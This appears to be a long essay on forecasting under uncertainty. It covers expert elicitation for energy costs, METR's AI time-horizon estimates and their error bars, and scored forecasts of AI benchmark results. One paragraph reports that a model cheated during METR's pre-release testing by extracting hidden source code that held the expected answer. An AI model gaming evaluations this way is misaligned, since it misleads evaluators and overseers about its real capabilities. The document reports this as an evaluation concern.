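Many analysts ask experts instead of extending trends. In an expert elicitation, researchers interview or survey specialists and ask each for a probability distribution, for example the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a technology's cost in 2030. Experts may know about a new factory or a laboratory result that has not yet affected the data. But they may also share the same assumptions or have a stake in the answer. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

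*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of the two approaches. It used 25 sets of expert forecasts, elicited between 2007 and 2016, and 25 sets of observed data. Six technologies had both kinds of data. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser. For these six, Meng and colleagues made forecasts from various past years with four models, some based on time and others on deployment. They then compared the models' and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The longest horizon was ten years.

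The models' ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Some of the experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost, and the four models differed in how often theirs did. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The researchers called for better elicitation methods to reduce experts' overconfidence.

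For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both approaches for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. Wind energy costs, for example, fell far faster after 2015 than experts had predicted that year, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the earlier survey had implied.

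Six technologies are not much evidence, though. If each median had an even chance of being too high or too low, and the technologies were independent, five or more of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The technologies were also not independent, because all the forecasts were for 2019 and many of the same policies affected several of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. It would also be unsafe to lower every future cost forecast because of this result. In Farmer and Lafond's longer tests the bias was in the opposite direction, and correcting for past bias had usually made the US outlook worse.

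Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them different questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts assess how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. The method uses data on comparable technologies to convert these assessments into a range of learning rates. In tests on three solar and wind technologies, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is promising for technologies with no cost history, but checking for overlap is a looser test than scoring a probability distribution, because a very wide range overlaps with almost anything.

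### The dispute over probabilities for scenarios

The longest-running argument about probabilities in this field concerns emissions. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. The following year, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is, and that if experts do not provide them, less knowledgeable users will make up their own. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, replied in the same journal that emissions depend on what societies choose. They argued that probabilities based on repeated observation make sense for natural systems but not for these choices, because nobody can observe the century more than once to see how often people choose each path.

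The US outlook supports Schneider's concern. A reader who took the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios as the limits of what was plausible would have been wrong about 86% of the time, and would have done much better with a simple normal distribution. Kaack and colleagues note that policy analysts often use such projections as forecasts with little or no discussion of uncertainty, though they did not study how readers interpret scenarios. Granger Morgan, one of those colleagues, and David Keith had argued in 2008 that detailed scenarios make people overconfident, because a vivid story seems more probable than it is.

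Experts' probabilities would not necessarily be better than users' own. Even the specialists in the cost comparison gave ranges that were too narrow. The distributions that did well were based on records of past errors. Such records exist for the US outlook and for many technologies, but not for emissions in 2100.

Energy use, fuel prices and the cost of solar panels all depend on the choices of governments, companies and consumers, but forecasters can still estimate probabilities for them over horizons of about ten years. Past forecast errors already include the effects of unexpected laws, wars and investment booms, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how far such surprises usually move electricity sales without predicting a particular law. Distributions based on those errors beat the scenarios.

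Grübler and Nakićenović's argument is stronger for longer horizons. The US outlooks from 1982 to 2016 cover fewer than three separate 12-year periods, so nobody can say with much confidence how well a method would do 30 years ahead, let alone 80. At such horizons, most of the uncertainty in Farmer and Lafond's formula comes from not knowing the trend, and the formula assumes that the true trend never changes. Meng and colleagues' results show how policy can change a trend within a decade. There is no record with which to check the calibration of a probability for emissions in 2100, though it can still express someone's considered belief.

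Whether scenarios need probabilities also depends on who is using them. A government deciding whether to tax carbon needs to know what would happen with and without the tax, and has little use for the probability that it will adopt one. A company planning a gas-fired power station does not control the tax, so it needs a probability for it. Suppose the station has a 10% chance of making a profit with the tax and a 60% chance without it. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance of the tax, the station's overall chance of making a profit is 35%. The company cannot use the two scenarios to decide whether to build without at least assuming a probability for the tax.

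Forecasters can serve both kinds of user by attaching probabilities to outcomes within each scenario. Way and colleagues (2022) combined probabilistic forecasts of technology costs with three scenarios for the global energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels, even before counting climate benefits. They did not need to estimate how likely governments were to choose the rapid transition. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* estimates how likely countries are to adopt technologies such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars as fast as the energy transition requires. It notes that most projections describe an optimal path, and that even projections meant to be realistic often turn out wrong.

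## METR's time horizons and their error bars

Energy forecasters can check their forecasts against meter readings, but an AI model's capabilities can't be measured directly, so evaluators estimate them from results on test tasks. The best-known estimate is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues). A 50% time horizon of two hours means that an AI model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours is the person's time, and a model that completes such a task is usually several times faster.

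METR publishes a confidence interval with each horizon, and many forecasts of AI progress start from these estimates.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them generally the same instructions as the AI models, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

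In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from about 170 tasks to 228, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The new suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection. The tasks range in length from about a second to less than 30 hours, and similar tasks form 79 families. Each AI model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

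METR then fits a logistic curve to the results of each AI model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve crosses 50% at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are close to METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these probabilities:

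| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 80% time horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. The curve averages over tasks of similar length on which a model's success rate varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

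METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a sample from a larger pool. A program draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. It indicates how much the estimate might have changed if METR had written other tasks of the same kind.

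### Why the intervals became so wide

Thomas Kwa of METR, in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, give these figures for two successive Anthropic models:

| AI model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

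The upper end of each interval is more than 11 times the lower end. For earlier models, the ratio was usually about four, or a factor of about two in each direction. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Very short tasks reveal little about where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. If the slope is known, the information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success and 0.02 for one with a 98% chance. One attempt near the horizon therefore gives as much information as about 13 attempts at tasks with a 98% chance. But the suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. According to Cotra, who works at METR, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

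The curve is also shallow, so a small change in success rate produces a large change in the time horizon. If Opus 4.6 succeeded at 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, a difference of about two tasks out of 19, the same slope would put its horizon at almost 24 hours.

The interval extends further upwards because the suite has many tasks of an hour or two and none above 30 hours. When the bootstrap leaves out several of the hardest tasks, the fitted curve may still be above 50% at the longest remaining task, so the horizon is extrapolated to lengths METR never tested. More attempts at the same tasks would not fix this. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

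Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, all the models' measured time horizons will be too long. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

### How much depends on the curve

The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on different selections of tasks, so it cannot detect errors in the analysis itself. In March 2026, METR corrected one such error, a penalty on steep slopes that had made all the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

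Alexander Barry of METR then tested other modelling choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He fitted 11 other kinds of curve. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

Barry also found that failures on easy tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. When he changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

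The choice of tasks mattered even more. Excluding the tasks METR has published, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The five RE-Bench problems accounted for nearly all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

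Most of these alternatives gave estimates inside the published intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is a weak test. Most also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, a pattern the intervals do not show, so their effects would not cancel out as random errors might.

### Scoring the curves on tasks they had not seen

Nobody observes an AI model's true horizon, so the interval can't be scored like a forecast of electricity demand. But the curve used to estimate the horizon also gives a probability of success for every task, and we can score those probabilities with proper scoring rules. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks.

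The 79 task families were divided into five groups. Each statistical model was fitted to four groups and used to predict the results in the fifth, and this was repeated until each group had served as the test. Keeping each family within one group made the test harder, because a statistical model fitted to one task in a family can already estimate the difficulty of the others well.

Their baseline was a version of METR's curve that Barry had also tried, with the same slope β for all AI models. It predicted unseen tasks better than METR's usual version, which estimates a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian then proposed two alternatives. The first, Model 1, has the form

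log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

where α is the ability of the AI model and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's curve, f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In Model 1, f is a flexible curve that can bend but never falls, and it is the same for all 26 AI models.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take a person ten minutes may not be equally hard for AI. Tasks in the same family share part of their difficulty. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks.

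Nguyen and Fithian used twelve metrics, combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. The scores were the log score, the Brier score, and two that directly evaluated the stated horizons, at success levels around 50% and 80%. The weightings counted every task equally, counted every task family equally, or fell between the two.

These horizon scores work much like the pinball loss. At the 80% level, each failure on a task shorter than the stated horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. If the AI model's real chance of completing a task is p, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p) when the stated horizon is longer than the task and 0.2p when it is shorter. The first is lower when p is above 80%, so the expected penalty is lowest when the stated horizon is the length at which the chance of success falls to 80%. The Brier score is twice this kind of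 score integrated over all levels from 0 to 1, just as the CRPS is twice the integrated pinball loss.

Both new models scored better on average than the baseline on all twelve metrics. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For most individual AI models, the difference could not be distinguished from zero, so the evidence comes from pooling them.

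The fitted f explains why the six stood out. It is nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Elsewhere it rises in a nearly straight line. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look equal on METR's chart.

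The new curves substantially changed the estimated horizons of the six AI models, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. In calculating those intervals, METR allowed for a different selection of tasks but assumed that the straight line was right. For the strongest AI models, the three curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian's work therefore improves estimates from a few years ago more than it narrows the uncertainty about current ones.

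Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that METR's chart measures progress in ability well, and that METR went wrong mainly in converting ability into human time within the flat region. After rescaling, Model 2's ability scores almost match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. They warn that there may be other flat or steep regions at longer task lengths, which a straight line would again hide.

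### Errors in the human times

All of these methods treat each task's length as known, although these lengths are estimates. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, people typically made about four timed attempts per task, and 29% of tasks had only an expert's estimate. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

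Such noise probably makes the strongest AI models look better than they are. Some tasks that seem to take 20 hours are actually shorter, because the testers were slow or an expert overestimated the length. An AI model that solves them gets credit for 20-hour work. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. He puts little weight on the exact figure and could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

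*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans when calculating the final results. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. The increase is modest because independent errors in the lengths of many tasks partly cancel out.

A systematic error would matter much more. If all the recorded times were too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. One possible source of such an error is METR's treatment of failed attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, but METR uses only the times from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler included the failures, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. Kwa defends leaving them out, arguing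 that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Barry's correction for noise lowers the horizons instead, and the published intervals include neither correction.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI models were rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. A horizon measured on the new tasks cannot be compared directly with the 12 hours measured in February, because the difference would reflect the change of tasks as well as progress.

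The update also included tasks that a program cannot easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable tasks therefore does not imply equal ability at a researcher's other work.

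The bootstrap cannot account for this gap, because it only resamples tasks that METR has already chosen. Those tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria, while much real work depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of a company's code. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who knows the project. It has also found that AI models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

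The horizon also depends on the field. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. In some fields, the time a task takes humans may be the wrong scale altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economic tasks in which it poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

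Cheating by the model also makes its time horizon uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR states that the measured horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. An evaluator can count them as failures, count them as successes or discard them, and each choice gives a different horizon and confidence interval.

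Workplace data suggest that the gap between tests and real work can be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from a general index of AI capabilities instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The companies' work also differs from METR's tasks. Still, both ratios are much larger than the factor of two that METR's intervals once spanned in each direction.

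The research group Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving six AI models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks and the standard come from a single organisation, but the tasks were not written to be graded automatically.

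### A measurement, a trend and a forecast

METR's chart shows the time horizons of AI models with error bars and a trend line. The error bars cover only the uncertainty in each model's horizon as measured on METR's tasks, not the uncertainty about the trend or the next model.

The trend in time horizons is in some ways more certain than any single model's horizon. Its slope gives the doubling time, and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons changed by much more. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. Kwa considers the long-run slope more important than the horizon of any particular model, and the wide range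 of the data, from seconds to hours, helps to estimate the slope precisely.

Errors that grow with task length affect the slope of the trend. Suppose METR's length estimates are correct for the shorter tasks but double the true length for the longest. If horizons seemed to grow tenfold in a year as AI models moved from the shorter tasks to the longest, the true growth was only fivefold, and the doubling time was 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Most of the longer tasks in the earlier suites had no measured human completion times, so METR could not exclude such an error. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, though this cannot be tested with the public data. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the true trend would be steeper.

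The period that an analyst chooses can matter more than either of these errors:

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| 2024 | 6.1 months |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months |
| Recent AI models on the January 2026 suite | 3.6 months |

The second and third figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), which gives them in days. The fourth follows from the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis that forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. A confidence interval for the slope over one period excludes uncertainty about which period best predicts the future.

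A forecast for a future AI model has to combine all of these uncertainties. Suppose that the best current model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction, that the doubling time over the next year will be between 3 and 4.5 months, and that the best model in a year's time may be a factor of 1.5 above or below the trend. The range of doubling times alone means growth of between 6 and 16 times over the year. If all three are 95% ranges, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction after one year. With the same range of doubling times, this rises to 3.4 after two years. The uncertainty about today's horizon stays the same, but the uncertainty about the trend accumulates, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs.

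This range would apply to the true horizon on a fixed kind of task. A published estimate will also have measurement error, and a new task suite may change the scale. The forecaster therefore has to specify which tasks and which method of analysis will settle the question. Leaving out METR's public tasks, for example, lowered an estimate of 12 hours to about seven.

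## Scored forecasts of AI test results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. Companies and testers publish the scores, so people can forecast the best score and check the forecast later, much as they do with electricity demand. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) evaluates one such attempt. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the prediction platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave their forecasts as probability distributions and competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

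### Early surprises on MATH and MMLU

MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested the recognition of actions in videos and of images with small changes designed to mislead the model. These were the results after the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
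|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until June 2025, so progress was almost three years ahead of their forecast. But the record was only about 7% until the day their forecast of 12.7% came due, when a model called Minerva raised it to 50.3%. If that forecast had come due a day earlier, it would have been too high.

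Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain some of the narrow intervals, but it can't explain the whole error on MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that didn't face this limit. The group gave about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%, the actual result in 2022.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the June 2023 results on MATH and MMLU. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were well inside his expected range. He judged the crowd forecast on Metaculus slightly better than his own. Hypermind's new forecast for MATH also contained the result, but its forecast for MMLU missed badly again. Its median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining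 two existing methods would already give about 74%.

He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had merely been lucky. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

The rules for which results counted mattered about as much as the forecasts. The paper that set the 2023 record on MATH also described a technique that added roughly ten percentage points, but the higher score did not count because the technique used data the rules excluded. Soon after the closing date, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, but the rules did not allow calculators.

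### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups gave probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached around the time they answered. By the final stage, the experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%.

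Steinhardt could not score the 2024 forecasts in 2023, so he compared them with newer Metaculus forecasts made with a year's more information. A result should have a 5% chance of exceeding a 95% quantile. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95% quantile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts' quantiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. This suggests that both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters more so, but the comparison is with other forecasts, not outcomes. The experts may also have done better because more of them knew about Minerva when they answered.

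### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A larger group of 421 people responded to a public survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. They were therefore not typical of AI researchers or of forecasters in general.

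Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the result:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
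| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert's solution.

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result. This is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only five outcomes, one shared by all the intervals for each benchmark. If the best Cybench score had been 62%, almost every Cybench interval would probably have contained it. The OSWorld figure is also less certain because Epoch AI later revised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

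Persistence is easy to beat when scores are rising, and the survey median beat it on all five benchmarks. The margin depends on which starting score is used, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median's skill was 73% relative to the original score of 55%, but 23% relative to o3's 71.7%. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was around 10% above.

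Respondents did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. OpenAI dropped one area and raised the level in the other three. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give a mean Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to tell much about skill.

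Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later.

### A statistical forecast of the same tests

At about the same time, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used statistical trends rather than forecasters' opinions to predict benchmark scores for January 2026. They took Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings by release date, then an S-shaped curve relating ratings to benchmark scores. They extended the line to predict a future rating and used the curve to convert it into a score.

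They first tested six such methods on 38 older models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier models and using it to predict the scores of later ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points for the method based on ratings and 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method that replaced the ratings with a common factor across benchmarks had the smallest error, 8.2 points, but ratings were available for more of the leading models.

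Their forecasts distinguished between models in a simple set-up and models with the best publicly known tools and prompts:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are the best published scores, so the fair comparison is with the statistical model's forecasts for the best set-up. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey of several hundred people made nearly the same errors, at 7 points too high and 20 points too low. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that either is right, as it was for the two laws of technology costs.

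These forecasts for January 2026 were single values, but Pimpale and colleagues also calculated distributions for the dates when scores would reach 90%, or 1 on RE-Bench, by refitting their method to 10,000 random resamples of the data. Like METR's confidence intervals, these distributions do not account for the possibility that the fitted curves are wrong. The researchers warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored models' growing use of computing power while answering.

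### Metaculus's record on AI questions

The largest record comes from Metaculus, which analysed 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions about AI. It scored both the community prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts, and the Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result towards the extremes.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
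|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Reference forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The CRPS figures are fractions of each question's range. The community's skill relative to the reference forecasts was 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on numerical ones. But the reference forecasts were weak, since they gave every event a probability of 50% and used a uniform distribution over every range. A trend line would have been a harder test, because almost any sensible forecast beats a uniform distribution if the question's author chooses a very wide range.

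Critics had described the Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.207 as close to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets poor Brier scores on hard questions. Metaculus responded to the critics by simulating outcomes as if the community's probabilities were exactly right, and found that the community would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The analysis contains a sign of overconfidence, though it does not report interval coverage. The community beat the Metaculus prediction by more on the log score than on the CRPS. Metaculus explains that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions and that moving the community's forecasts towards the extremes made this worse.

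Many of the questions were about laws, funding or company strategy rather than test results. Metaculus also averaged each forecast's score over the whole time a question was open, so the figures mix early forecasts with late ones and can't be compared with the results of a forecast made exactly one year ahead. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred.

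### Scoring a forecast of the time horizon

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles were 15, 24 and 40 hours. When she made the forecast, the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. She had come third in the 2025 survey, which is a reason to take her forecast seriously.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The table gives the pinball losses for this result and for a hypothetical result of 100 hours. The last two rows repeat the calculation with base-2 logarithms of the quantiles and the result, so that one unit is one doubling.

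| Result and unit | Loss at 20% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 80% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, in hours | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 100, in hours | 17.0 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| 27, in doublings | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100, in doublings | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

The forecast's score would be about 16 times as bad with a result of 100 hours as with 27 hours if the score is measured in hours, but only about seven times as bad if it is measured in doublings.

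The loss also has to be compared with that of a reference forecast. Cotra notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. We can use 20 hours as the reference and repeat it for all three quantiles, as the organisers of the 2014 energy competition did with the previous year's demand. For a result of 27 hours, the reference's loss is 3.5 hours or 0.22 doublings, and Cotra's skill is 38% in hours and 43% in doublings. As in that competition, some of the gain comes from giving a range instead of a single number.

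### Hours or doublings?

Both units give a proper score, so Cotra's best strategy was to report the same quantiles either way. But the choice of unit can change which of two imperfect forecasters scores better.

Suppose a second reference forecast extends the faster trend of 2025, with a doubling every 4.4 months. From a start of 4 hours 49 minutes, it reaches about 37 hours after 13 months. The result was 27 hours, so the slower trend's forecast was too low by a factor of 1.35 and the faster trend's was too high by a factor of 1.37. Measured in doublings, their losses are almost equal, at 0.22 and 0.23. Measured in hours, the slower trend seems clearly better, with a loss of 3.5 against 5.0, but only because overestimating by a given factor produces a larger error in hours than underestimating by the same factor.

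Logarithms suit a quantity that grows exponentially, because otherwise the latest forecasts dominate any average over several years. If a median forecast is too low by a factor of two, the penalty is half an hour when the outcome is 2 hours and 50 hours when the outcome is 200 hours, so the second error counts 100 times as much as the first. Measured in doublings, both penalties are 0.5. For similar reasons, Kaack and colleagues used logarithms for energy prices, and Farmer and Lafond used them for technology costs.

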